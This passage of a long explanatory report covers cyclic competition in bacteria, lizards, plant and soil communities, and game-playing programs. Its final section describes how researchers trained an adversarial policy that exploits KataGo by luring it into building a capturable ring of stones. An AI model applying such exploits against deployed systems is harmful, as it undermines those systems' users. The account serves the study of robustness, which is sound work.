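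These results are good evidence that the strains displace one another in a living gut in the expected order, but not evidence of lasting coexistence. A single strain usually dominated each mouse, and in the E1 experiment the producer had disappeared from all but two cages by week 7. Diversity vanished fastest from individual mice, more slowly from cages, and slowest from the whole set of cages. Kirkup and Riley attributed the losses partly to the small number of separate populations. Each cage had only three, compared with at least 32 patches on each of Kerr's plates, so a brief surge by one strain could eliminate another. They argued that wild mice, which live in groups of 5 to 100 with little movement between groups, would give the strains more refuges.

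The producer also reappeared 14 times after vanishing from the samples. Mutation was very unlikely to have recreated its toxin genes, so small populations had probably survived undetected in the mice. In *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*, a news report on the study, Blackman noted that some others "remain to be convinced" that a cycle was occurring.

### Three toxins of unequal strength

Liao and colleagues argued that a seven-day experiment cannot show whether a cycle preserves diversity over longer periods, especially if some members displace their victims faster than others. Their engineered strains, introduced in the previous section as a test of survival of the weakest, let them measure these differences and reverse the loop.

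Each strain made a different toxin and was immune to its own toxin and to that of the strain it killed, so only the third strain could kill it. The red strain's toxin stopped cells making proteins and killed the green strain. The green strain's toxin cut DNA and killed the blue strain. The blue strain's toxin damaged membranes and killed the red strain. All three grew at similar rates, so the cycle depended only on killing, whereas the older system also needed the strains' growth rates to fall in a particular order.

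The researchers first mixed all three strains in equal amounts and spread them on plates at five densities, covering a 10,000-fold range. Blue took over at four of the five. At the other density, all three strains lasted for the full 30 days because a small patch of green survived red's initial attack and could then spread into areas occupied by blue. The strains generally coexisted for longer when the plates started with fewer cells, because cells with more empty space around them could form larger colonies, whose edges shielded the interior from toxin. Blue also won when a robot placed the colonies in a regular grid to reduce the role of chance in their positions.

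To find out why blue kept winning, the researchers let each pair compete on agar. Red eliminated green before day 5, green eliminated blue by day 6, and blue needed 7 days to eliminate red. Tests in liquid confirmed that red had the strongest toxin and blue the weakest.

Blue might have won because it had the weakest toxin, or because it killed red, the strongest strain. In the second case, red may have eliminated green so quickly that blue only had to displace red. To separate these explanations, Liao and colleagues swapped the immunity genes to reverse the loop, while keeping the strength of each toxin the same. Red now killed blue, blue killed green, and green killed red. If the strain that killed the strongest always won, green should now have taken over, but blue won again.

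This agrees with Berr and colleagues' equations, in which the member that beats the weakest killer is the most likely to die out first. That member was green in the original loop and red in the reversed one. In both loops, its extinction left blue alone with the strain that blue could kill.

The comparison is not exact, because those equations assume complete mixing and the bacteria grew on plates. The researchers also ran each arrangement only once at each density, so confidence in the result depends on its consistency across densities and loop directions rather than on repeated trials. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a cycle is not enough to preserve its members, because two of the three strains usually died out even though every strain had a counter and contact was local.

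In the researchers' simulations, all three strains could persist across a much wider range of toxin strengths when they started in three separate clusters instead of alternating in a grid. In the grid, the weakest strain was more likely to take over when it started with a smaller share. As in the other results, the strain that benefited was not the one with the apparent advantage.

### Tuning growth rates

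Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014), in *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, returned to the colicin E2 system of producer, sensitive and resistant strains, but changed the order of their growth rates. They did this with a red fluorescent protein, of a kind researchers often use to make strains visible, which also slowed its host's growth by 13 to 24 percent, depending on the strain and the conditions. The team could make three versions of the community by giving the protein to a different strain each time.

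In the cyclic version, the sensitive strain grew fastest and the producer slowest. In the hierarchical version, the resistant strain outgrew both others, and the producer still killed the sensitive strain. In an intermediate version, the resistant and sensitive strains grew at nearly the same rate.

The team put a drop of mixed bacteria on agar and let the colony spread for 48 hours. They counted a strain as a survivor if it held at least one stable section of the colony's edge, from which it could reach new ground. The results depended on both the growth rates and the producer's starting share:

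| Version | Survivors from equal shares | Survivors when the producer started at one tenth of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | Resistant and producer | All three |
| Hierarchical | Resistant | Resistant |
| Intermediate | Resistant | Resistant and sensitive |

Even the cyclic version lost one of its three strains when they started in equal proportions. Kerr's plates had started with separate droplets of each strain, but here the producers were spread throughout the drop. A bursting producer can inhibit sensitive cells up to 100 to 400 micrometres away, so few sensitive cells were out of range. With one tenth as many producers, some sensitive cells escaped the toxin and grew outwards.

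In the team's simulation of the cyclic version, all three strains survived in only 24 percent of runs, even at the most favourable starting share. The team also expected the sensitive strain to dominate the edge eventually because it grew fastest. The experiment therefore shows that a cycle's members can expand together for two days, but not that they can coexist permanently.

The team also varied the toxin's reach in the simulation. The starting share of producers that gave the most coexistence fell as the reach increased, roughly in proportion to the reach raised to the power −2.46. Doubling the reach therefore cut that share to about a fifth. When the three strains started in equal shares, they needed a toxin with a characteristic range of about 50 micrometres to coexist, whereas the real toxin's range was about 125 micrometres.

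Weber and colleagues also found that strains could coexist without a rock-paper-scissors cycle. In their simulations, three strains could share the expanding edge even when the producer grew fastest, which would put it at the top of a hierarchy. The producer's small starting share offset its advantages for a while.

### Nutrients and flow

The type of food can change how much toxin the producer releases, and so change how the strains compete. Hol, Voges and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community*, put producer, sensitive and resistant strains into tiny habitats of 85 chambers linked by corridors. The sensitive strain barely grew and nearly disappeared when the bacteria fed on amino acids, but on glucose it multiplied within 20 micrometres of growing producers.

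Producers feeding on glucose still made toxin. In cultures that were still growing rapidly, about 22 percent of producer cells had switched on their colicin genes in glucose, compared with 17 percent in amino acids. In glucose, however, a regulatory protein called CsrA kept most of these cells from bursting, so the toxin stayed inside. When the researchers used a mutant producer that could not hold back its toxin, the sensitive strain no longer survived alongside it. The three strains had therefore coexisted because the producer released little toxin, without a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

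Distance could also protect the sensitive strain. Hol and colleagues used a rich medium in which this strain could not survive close to producers. They introduced the producers at one end of the habitat and the other two strains at the opposite end, about 13 millimetres away. All three grew to high densities, with an empty strip several hundred micrometres wide between the producers and the other two strains.

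In *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023) followed a similar community for longer. They grew a strain that produces colicin A with sensitive and resistant strains for 14 days in 3D-printed chambers with a constant flow of liquid, as in a gut. They tested three mixtures of amino acids and glucose at two flow rates, with five replicates of each combination.

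For all three mixtures, the sensitive strain grew fastest and the producer slowest when grown separately. Liquid from a producer culture killed more than 40 percent of sensitive cells in half an hour. The strains therefore met the usual conditions for a cycle, yet the researchers saw no clear cycling and no sign that coexistence would last.

With plenty of amino acids, the producer made up more than 80 percent of the population from the second day onwards, although neither rival died out. With few amino acids, it never exceeded 10 percent. Producer cells actively releasing toxin were about ten times as common when amino acids were plentiful as when they were scarce. The researchers expected the resistant strain to overtake the producer eventually even with plenty of amino acids, but two weeks was not long enough.

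When amino acids were scarce, the flow rate determined which of the other strains prevailed. Fast flow favoured the sensitive strain because it washed the toxin away. Under slow flow, the resistant strain kept gaining for several days after the producer population had crashed, because toxin remained in the chamber. In simple models, a competitor stops doing harm when it disappears, but this experiment shows that this assumption can fail.

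Kuhn and colleagues sampled each chamber only once a day, so they could have missed fast cycles or cycles confined to small areas, but they thought it more likely that the toxin had spread too quickly. In their simulation, cells never moved, but the cycle still broke down if the toxin spread instantly. Sensitive cells then died at random all over the grid, and the resistant strain could take the vacant space as easily as the producer could. If the toxin barely spread, it cleared too little space for the producer to grow into. Cycles appeared at intermediate rates of spread. Local contact between cells therefore isn't enough to protect a cycle, because the harm they do to one another must also stay fairly local.

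### The evolution of restraint

In all these experiments, the researchers set the strength of each competitor and hoped that it would not change. But bacteria evolve, and Frean and Abraham argued (see the previous section) that selection within a species favours its most competitive individuals, even when their success harms the species. *Bacteria develop restraint for survival in a rock-paper-scissors community* (2011), a news report on research by Joshua Nahum and colleagues at the University of Washington, describes an exception in some structured communities with a cycle, where organisms are more likely to survive if they evolve some restraint that allows their competitors to survive.

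The reason is probably the same one that helps the weakest member of a cycle. If a mutation makes some resistant cells grow faster, they displace nearby producers sooner, and the sensitive cells that those producers were killing can then move in.

In a well-mixed population, this harm would affect all resistant cells equally, and faster-growing mutants would still outcompete slower ones. When cells stay close to their relatives, the harm falls mainly on the descendants of the mutants that caused it, so selection can favour the slower type. This restraint needs no foresight, but it depends on the cycle. A resistant cell would gain nothing by growing more slowly if there were no sensitive strain to displace resistant cells that overgrow.

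### Laboratory strains and wild populations

Majeed and colleagues report that fewer than 5 percent of *E. coli* strains in samples from mammal guts were sensitive to colicins, while 10 to 50 percent produced at least one colicin and 50 to 90 percent were resistant. If the colicin cycle kept wild strains coexisting, sensitive bacteria should be reasonably common, since they hold resistant bacteria in check. A cycle can include a rare member, but Majeed and colleagues found the figures puzzling enough to look for another explanation.

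In some contests, both strains make toxins. A small dose of a rival's colicin can prompt a producer to release more of its own, and the strongest colicins provoke the strongest response. Colicin E2, for example, increased the activity of the genes for colicin A about 90-fold, whereas colicin A increased the activity of the genes for colicin E2 only 1.5-fold. Strains with potent toxins therefore face heavy retaliation, and in well-mixed conditions, producers of weak toxins displaced them. On surfaces, each strain held its own territory, which slowed the contest so much that both could persist for a long time. As in rock-paper-scissors competition, the weaker competitor prevails and rivals can live side by side, but these contests involve only two strains and no cycle.

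The laboratory strains, by contrast, formed cycles because researchers had chosen or built them to do so. Kerr's team and Kirkup and Riley obtained their resistant strains by exposing sensitive bacteria to colicin and keeping the survivors, Weber and colleagues adjusted the growth rates, and Liao and colleagues engineered the whole cycle into the bacteria's genes. Kerr's undisturbed plates show that a cycle can maintain diversity that mixing would destroy, at least for a week. To learn how often competitors form a cycle without such help, ecologists have to study species that nobody selected for the purpose.

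## Lizards, reefs, plants and soil: how common cycles are in nature

The most famous cycle in a wild population is among the males of a small North American lizard. Studies published since 2017 have confirmed parts of the original account and overturned others. In surveys of whole communities, ecologists found few or no cycles when they used experiments, and more when they used field observations.

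### The side-blotched lizard

Each spring, the throats of male side-blotched lizards (*Uta stansburiana*) turn orange, blue or yellow, and males of each colour pursue mates differently. Zimmer (2026), in a New York Times article on the history of the research, describes orange males that guard as many as six females and blue males that guard one or two and help other blue males in fights. Yellow males hold no territory and mate secretly with females that other males guard. This gives a cycle:

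- Orange defeats blue by force, taking over its females.
- Blue defeats yellow by staying close to its mates and chasing intruders away.
- Yellow defeats orange by slipping into a territory too large for its owner to watch.

Defeating a rival here means leaving more offspring. A yellow male would lose a fight with an orange one, but he can leave more offspring without fighting.

The biologist Barry Sinervo marked the lizards at a site in the dry hills of central California and returned each year to count the survivors. In *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), he and Curtis Lively reported on the years 1990 to 1995. They estimated payoffs from maps of the lizards' territories, which showed how many females a male could reach and how much he had to share them with males of each colour. A rare orange male did well among blue males, a rare blue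 male among yellow ones, and a rare yellow male among orange ones. Their model predicted that each colour's share of the males would oscillate, and the yearly counts showed that it did. Orange was the most common colour for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, and then orange again.

Six yearly counts cover little more than one such cycle, so on their own they are weak evidence that it repeats. The result might also depend on the site. The side-blotched lizards at Pomona College's field station live on flat ground instead of rocky outcrops, and the college treats it as an open question whether they behave the same way.

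### What a longer record changed

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) returned to the question in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, using counts from 1990 to 2013 and three experimental populations. The researchers had created these populations in 1999 by stocking other rock outcrops with the offspring of laboratory crosses, making a different colour the most common on each. The four populations therefore started at different stages of the cycle.

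Earlier work had measured a male's success by how many young he fathered, and related this to the colours of his neighbours. Friedman and colleagues used a broader measure, the share of each colour among the next generation of adult males, which also reflects whether the young survive. They then looked for the payoffs that made the observed sequence of counts most likely under a replicator equation with random disturbances.

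The new estimates confirmed the cycle in one respect. Yellow does best when orange is common, blue does best when yellow is common, and orange does best when blue is common. But the type that does worst had changed:

| Most common colour | Order of success, from young fathered | Order of success, from adult sons |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | Yellow, orange, blue | Yellow, blue, orange |
| Blue | Orange, blue, yellow | Orange, yellow, blue |
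| Yellow | Blue, yellow, orange | Blue, orange, yellow |

In the new order, every colour does worst when it is common. Friedman and colleagues suggest this may be because adult males treat young males of their own colour most harshly, or because females prefer rare males.

On the older estimates, orange outperforms blue whichever of the two is common, so orange would displace blue if they were the only competitors. On the newer estimates, the rarer of the two does better, so they would coexist. The other two pairs would also coexist. If the 2017 payoffs are right, then, no colour displaces another, as this report's definition of a cycle requires. The three colours would coexist because each has an advantage when rare, and the rock-paper-scissors pattern would determine only which rare colour gains most.

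The new payoffs also changed the explanation of the cycle's length. The older estimates implied a slow spiral towards constant shares, with a little noise. The new ones imply that, with average weather and population density, the lizards would settle much faster, reaching about 38 percent orange, 40 percent blue and 22 percent yellow within five to eight years, even if nearly all of them started as one colour. The oscillations would soon fade under those conditions, but in the field they recur every four to five years.

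Friedman and colleagues attribute this to changes in the payoffs. They counted the hours each summer when the air was hotter than 37.4°C, the temperature the lizards prefer, because hot spells keep young lizards from being active and may affect some colours more than others. Temperature and crowding moved the equilibrium a long way from one year to the next, in many years to a point where one colour would eventually disappear. The population was therefore moving toward an equilibrium that kept changing. With these effects included, the model reproduced the four-to-five-year oscillations for the first time.

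Weather also synchronized the four lizard populations within ten generations. In the spatial models described earlier, heavy movement endangers a cycle by bringing every place to the same stage. The lizards show that a shared shock can also synchronize places, even if few individuals move between them.

### Two genetic types, three strategies

*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) found only two versions of the gene for colour. Most of the earlier work had assumed that a single gene came in three versions, one for each colour.

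Corl and colleagues compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found one region that differed consistently between the two colours. It lies next to a gene involved in making both pigments and chemicals that affect behaviour. All 44 orange males had two copies of the "orange" version, while 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the "blue" version. Yellow males had no version of their own. The researchers estimate that about 91 percent of them carry the blue version, which makes them genetically similar to blue males.

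The most likely explanation is that a male with the blue version of the gene turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Some yellow males turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory becomes free. In field surveys over 14 years, blue and yellow tended to rise and fall together, and both fell when orange rose. This also fits the explanation, because if three versions of the gene were competing, an increase in blue should slightly reduce yellow.

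The best-known natural example of three coexisting types seems to consist of two lineages (heritable types), one of which can follow either of two strategies. An observer who counted strategies would overestimate the number of independent competitors.

The finding also weakens the 2017 estimates, because Friedman and colleagues converted throat colours into counts of orange, blue and yellow gene versions, and the yellow version appears not to exist. Their records of colour changes are unaffected, but the payoffs need to be estimated again with the corrected genetics.

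Corl and colleagues rebuilt the population model, using payoffs from the earlier studies of territory and paternity. Letting some males with the blue version of the gene become yellow made the system much more robust. In simulations of 100 lizards over 1,000 generations, the old model with three gene versions lost at least one of them in 91 percent of runs. With two versions, and 40 percent of the males that carried the blue version becoming yellow, the loss rate was 3 percent. When the simulated males adjusted the proportion of blue to yellow according to how common orange was, no run lost a version. But if too few males became yellow, orange came to dominate, as one would expect given that yellow beats orange.

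One form of the new model produced cycles of six generations, close to the five years seen in the field, whereas the old model's cycles took 44 generations. But only some forms of the new model cycled at all, and Corl and colleagues accept that climate or competition among females may contribute. The evidence for a cycle in these lizards is good, but its mechanism is less certain than textbooks suggest.

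This account also helps explain how cycles begin. If paper appears by mutation in a population of rock, it displaces rock before scissors appears, so no rock is left to beat scissors. All three strategies need to be present almost at once, which is unlikely if each requires its own mutation. But if one genetic type can already play two strategies, a single mutation can supply the third. Blue and yellow males may have existed together before orange ones evolved.

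### Populations that lost a colour

*Selective loss of polymorphic mating types* (Corl and others, 2010) surveyed the species' range and found that the three-colour system is millions of years old and that populations have lost it repeatedly. Corl and colleagues now count eight separate losses. Friedman and colleagues, using the 2010 data, counted seven losses of yellow and two of blue.

Yellow males' vulnerability is probably related to the length of the breeding season. They father most of their young in the later clutches of eggs, and the cooler, shorter summers in the north leave less time for these clutches. Many northern populations have only orange males, or only orange and blue. Friedman and colleagues' climate model predicted the frequencies of all three colours in populations across the species' range better than chance. For orange and blue, this remained true after the researchers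 accounted for shared ancestry between populations.

The models predict an all-orange population once yellow, which beats orange, has disappeared. Populations with both orange and blue are harder to explain with a strict cycle, because orange should displace blue once yellow is gone. These populations may still be becoming all orange, or orange and blue may each do better when rare, as the 2017 payoffs imply.

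In either case, a change in the surroundings was enough to break the cycle, even without a new, stronger competitor, because it removed the advantage that one member depended on.

### A lizard that looked similar

The European common wall lizard (*Podarcis muralis*) also comes in three main colours (orange, white and yellow), as do at least ten other species of its genus. Biologists often assumed that these colours marked different mating strategies, as they do in the side-blotched lizard. Abalos, Pérez i de Lanuza and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use*.

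Researchers followed wild wall lizards on old stone terraces in the eastern Pyrenees for five springs, recording where each one lived and which females each male's range overlapped. They also set up ten enclosures with equal numbers of lizards of each colour. In the wild, lizards of different colours did not differ in how faithfully they stayed in one place, how much space they used, or how far the ranges of males and females overlapped. In the enclosures, colour made no difference to social behaviour, use of space or reproductive success.

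The enclosure experiment did not vary which colour was common, so it did not directly test whether rare types have an advantage. But the usual explanation of a lizard cycle requires lizards of different colours to behave differently, and in this species they apparently don't. Three types that have coexisted for a long time may therefore not be competing in a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

Long coexistence does not guarantee that competing forms will continue to coexist. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (Uller, 2026) describes the collapse of the three-colour system in Italian wall lizards. According to the Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026), an aggressive form nicknamed "Hulk" is spreading from the area around Rome, and yellow and orange throats vanish where it arrives.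 The Max Planck Society says the researchers studied 220 populations, while the University of Tasmania says they examined throat colours in more than 150. The colours had survived ice ages, but the researchers suspect that the Hulk form changes how males compete and mate, which upsets whatever balance had kept the colours together.

### Why the famous cases mislead

In *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (2006), Sinervo and Calsbeek concluded that rock-paper-scissors dynamics are common in nature. They drew up payoff tables for four mating systems with three types each and found cyclic payoffs in three: the side-blotched lizard, a damselfly with three kinds of female, and a marine isopod (a small crustacean) with three kinds of male. The exception was purple loosestrife, a plant with three forms of flower.

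However, three out of four is not an estimate of how often cycles occur, because Sinervo and Calsbeek looked only at species that already had three coexisting types. A cycle can help keep three types together, and species in which one type had displaced the others were left out, so the sample probably overrepresents cycles.

Their definition was also broad, because it counted two kinds of game. In a "true" rock-paper-scissors game, each rare type does better than one common type and worse than another. In an "apostatic" game, common types always lose to rare ones. For example, male damselflies learn to look for the most common kind of female and harass her, so females of the rare kinds lay more eggs. Any two of these kinds would coexist without the third. In the isopod, the payoffs imply that males that mimic females would displace those that guard harems, but the other two pairs would coexist.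 Only the lizard met the stricter standard, and the 2017 estimates later put that in doubt.

Abalos and colleagues write that work on the side-blotched lizard prompted many studies looking for similar strategies in other lizards with several colours. UC Santa Cruz announced a second species in which orange males use force, white males cooperate and yellow males deceive. Sinervo had expected to find more such games, but was surprised that even the colours were so similar. Yet after three decades, Corl and colleagues still describe examples in other species as rare. They add that biologists may have missed some, because most studies looked for three genetic types, while many species have three male strategies with some flexibility between them. That is plausible and a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't yet show how common the cycles are.

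### Surveys of whole communities

To better estimate how common cycles are, ecologists need to take the species that happen to live in one place, work out which species outcompete which, and count the cycles.

*Competitive Networks* (1979), by Leo Buss and Jeremy Jackson, is an early study of cycles on coral reefs in Jamaica. Sponges, bryozoans and other organisms compete for scarce space on the undersides of the corals, and one wins by growing over another. Buss and Jackson recorded these contests and found that they did not fit a single ranking. Some species formed loops, which Buss and Jackson proposed as a reason why no species takes over the whole surface. Their observations show that cycles occur in a wild community, but are weaker evidence that the cycles maintain its diversity, because nobody removed a loop to see what would happen. The count of loops also depends on how an observer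 treats mixed results, since each of two species can overgrow the other in different encounters. Loops are not common in every community of this kind. The bryozoans in the study mentioned earlier formed hierarchies.

Godoy, Stouffer and colleagues (2017) report the most direct test in plants in *Intransitivity is infrequent and fails to promote annual plant coexistence without pairwise niche differences*. They used field experiments to estimate how strongly 18 annual plant species compete with one another, and put the results into a model of population growth. Between 15 and 19 percent of the 816 possible triples of species were cyclic, somewhat fewer than the 25 percent expected if a coin toss decided each contest.

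Godoy and colleagues also tested whether cycles alone could allow these plants to coexist. Niche differences can help species coexist by making each one limit its own growth more than its rival's. When the researchers removed these differences from the model but kept the cycles, none of the cyclic triples could coexist. Even with the differences included, the model predicted coexistence for only four triples, cyclic or not.

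*Intransitive competition is widespread in plant communities and maintains their species richness* (Soliveres, Maestre and colleagues, 2015) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In large datasets from drylands and farmed grasslands, the researchers found intransitive competition at more than 65 percent of sites. Sites with more of it had more species. It also increased with aridity and decreased with intensive farming, perhaps because conditions vary more from year to year in dry places and less on intensively managed land.

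The two plant studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because one counted triples of species and the other counted sites. A community of five species contains ten triples. If each triple had an independent 15 percent chance of being cyclic, about 80 percent of such communities would contain at least one cycle. This figure is rough because triples that share species are not independent. Cycles can therefore be present at most sites even if few triples of species are cyclic.

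Soliveres and colleagues inferred the competitive relations from how abundant each species was rather than from contests. This method assumes that competition largely determines abundance. A link between intransitivity and the number of species could also run the other way, since a community with more species has more triples in which a cycle might occur. Godoy and colleagues measured competition directly and then tested whether cycles produced coexistence, so their study is the stronger evidence on that point, though it covers only one group of plants.

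*Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy and lack of non-transitive interactions* (Higgins, Friedman and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 strains that lived together in soil, which make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The strains formed a strong hierarchy, with no significant sign of cycles, in several laboratory environments. When the researchers grew many strains together, only the best competitors survived. Something other than a cycle must therefore keep the 20 strains together in the soil.

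Wright and Vetsigian (2016), in *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria*, found no cycles among soil bacteria that make antibiotics, although one might expect cycles like those among colicin producers. They added a few cells of one strain to a population of another and recorded whether the newcomers could spread. Many pairs were *bistable*, which means that whichever strain was already common kept the other out. Antibiotics helped common strains keep out rare ones, whereas in a cycle, a strain that beats the common one can always invade, even when it is rare.

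A likely reason for these hierarchies is that some qualities help against almost any rival. A bacterium that grows quickly on the available food has an advantage over most of its neighbours, and a plant that produces many seeds has an advantage over most other plants. A cycle can form only if strengths and weaknesses against particular rivals outweigh these general advantages, and do so in the right order to close the loop.

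The surveys are a better starting point than the lizards for judging the second premise, that AI lineages form a cycle, because nobody chose the surveyed organisms or today's AI lineages for being cyclic. Based on the surveys, any three competitors probably do not form a cycle, but AI lineages are so unlike plants and bacteria that the surveys cannot settle the question.

### Effects that appear only among three or more species

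Defenders of cycles can reply that testing species in pairs misses part of what happens in a community. Levine, Bascompte and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possibilities in *Beyond pairwise mechanisms of species coexistence in complex communities*. In an *interaction chain*, one species affects another indirectly through a third, while each pair's relation stays the same. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, because A helps C by suppressing B, the species that keeps C in check. In a *higher-order interaction*, the presence of a third species changes how the other two affect each other. A complete set of pair tests can reveal an interaction chain but not a higher-order interaction.

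The best evidence that this matters comes from Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*. They took 12 bacterial communities that had reached stable coexistence in the laboratory, isolated the members of each, and ran hundreds of contests between pairs under the same conditions. In most pairs, one species eliminated the other, even though the two had coexisted in the full community. A researcher who had seen only the pairs would have predicted that many of the species would die out.

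So the reply is right that pair tests can underestimate coexistence. But it gives less support to cycles as the explanation, because the contests between pairs were strongly hierarchical. If loops among pairs had held the 12 communities together, the experiment should have revealed them. Other members of the community must have changed the outcome in some other way, for example by releasing waste that a weaker competitor could use as food.

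Pair tests predict survival in small groups more reliably than this example suggests. In *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, Jonathan Friedman, Logan Higgins and Jeff Gore (2017) grew up to eight species of soil bacteria in different combinations. The results from pairs predicted which species would survive in groups of three with about 90 percent accuracy. For groups of seven or eight, they needed the results from groups of three to predict survival about as well.

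Another limitation, which may matter more for bacteria, is that laboratory surveys usually mix the competitors in liquid. Bäcker and colleagues point out that many experiments deliberately remove spatial structure this way, although models and experiments that include it often give very different results. Mixing should not hide who beats whom in a colicin cycle, but it can change the outcome of a contest that depends on local contact. For example, rare producers spread on a surface but fail in a flask. In soil, most bacteria live in small, disconnected patches within clumps of clay about 50 to 250 micrometres across. Strains from the same handful may therefore seldom meet, and a weak competitor can persist without a cycle in a patch that a stronger one has not reached.

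## Contests between programs and game-playing AI

Programs can play one another thousands of times under identical conditions, so researchers can measure who beats whom more completely than ecologists can. Researchers can also use games to study whether cycles become rarer as competitors improve, which the surveys of plants and bacteria did not cover. If cycles do become rarer, a cycle among today's AI lineages might disappear as those lineages become more capable.

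### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Height represents how strong a strategy is, and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength.

The argument is that people keep playing a game only if practice pays off, so better players must generally beat worse ones. The game must also allow several styles of play, each good against some opponents and bad against others. As players improve, style matters less and skill matters more, so the range of styles narrows at the top. It is also narrow at the bottom, because very few strategies lose to everything.

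In the simplest version, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Real games rarely fit this pattern, so Czarnecki and colleagues also sort strategies more loosely, using a *Nash equilibrium*, which here is a random mixture of strategies that no single strategy beats on average, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. They find the equilibrium for the whole set, put the strategies it uses into a first cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. Rock, paper and scissors all go into one cluster, while three strategies in a strict hierarchy each get their own. Large clusters therefore indicate cycles. A cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later one, but one of its members can still lose to a member of a later cluster.

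Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that very long cycles exist. Suppose two Go programs begin by filling their own halves of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Each half has 180 points, so the order can encode about 1,000 binary digits, enough to identify 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs. Each program reads its opponent's number and checks a shared table to see which of them should win. The other then loses on purpose, by resigning if necessary. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members. Even tic-tac-toe allows every possible pattern of results among 47 strategies.

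Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play this way. The proof shows that the spinning top is wide in the middle, but not that it is narrow at the upper end, which is the part that matters for highly capable AI. Their evidence for the narrow upper end is a test of nine games.

Eight of the nine games were board games, including Connect Four and tic-tac-toe. For each, the researchers created about 1,000 programs by varying how far ahead a program searched and the random choices it made, and they included some designed to lose. The ninth was StarCraft II, a computer war game, for which they used existing results from AI players. All nine games showed the expected shape. However, the Go boards were only three by three and four by four, instead of the usual 19 by 19. The samples also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies, since even tic-tac-toe has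 more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct ones.

Some games that theorists designed for study did not have this shape. In Blotto, two players each divide ten units among five battlefields, and whoever puts more units on a field wins it. An opponent who knows a player's division in advance can always beat it, so strong players have to keep varying theirs. The clusters in Blotto kept growing as play improved.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, tested the spinning-top hypothesis on more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) between human players. They grouped the players by Elo rating, a score that predicts how often one player should beat another, and worked out which groups beat which. Cycles were most common at middling ratings and rarer towards both ends, as the hypothesis predicts.

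The method may have produced part of this pattern. When two groups had never played each other, Li and colleagues filled in the result the ratings predicted, and predictions from a single rating cannot contain a cycle. If the strongest and weakest players had the fewest games on record, as seems likely, both ends of the rating scale would look less cyclic than they are.

### Self-play and AlphaStar's league

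Many game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, in which a program plays against the latest version of itself and adjusts towards whatever wins. This steadily improves the program when strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but not when they beat each other in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, without ever improving.

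One remedy is to train against many opponents at once. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a learner that kept a population of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. With a small population, the learner cycled through strategies without improving. Above a size that varied by game, it reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. But no population size helped in the Disc game, an artificial game consisting entirely of cycles.

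DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, is the best-known use of this remedy. It trained against a league of agents that included past versions and "exploiters", agents that look for weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues describe the exploiters as an explicit attempt to cover the game's cycles. In results among the final league's 900 agents, cycles emerged as the exploiters joined. DeepMind owned every agent and could keep the losers as training partners, so the league's variety does not show that systems with rival owners would coexist.

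Li and colleagues trained their Xiangqi program, JiangJun, against a population of its earlier versions, weighted according to a Nash equilibrium. It beat an ordinary self-play program in 85 percent of games. They also trained an attacker to exploit each program. The attackers won 8.4 percent of their games against JiangJun and 25.5 percent against the self-play program, so training against a population made the program harder to exploit but not invulnerable.

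### The weak program that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which had learned by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it had no special moves.

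The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. The researchers called it the "cyclic" adversary because of the ring, not because of a rock-paper-scissors cycle. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before it lost the ring.

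Searching more positions before each move helped KataGo, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

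Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo at Go, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary, which forms a rock-paper-scissors loop.

Wang and colleagues point out that the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few such loops around a player as strong as KataGo. If the only players were KataGo, the adversary and an amateur, the clustering method would put all three in the top cluster. The hypothesis can still be right about most strong players, because the programs in the nine-game test varied in search depth and random choices, and nobody had built them to beat a particular opponent. A strong player may rarely meet its counter by chance, even though someone who looks for one can find it. Deliberate search is more relevant to AI lineages, since companies can study their rivals' products.

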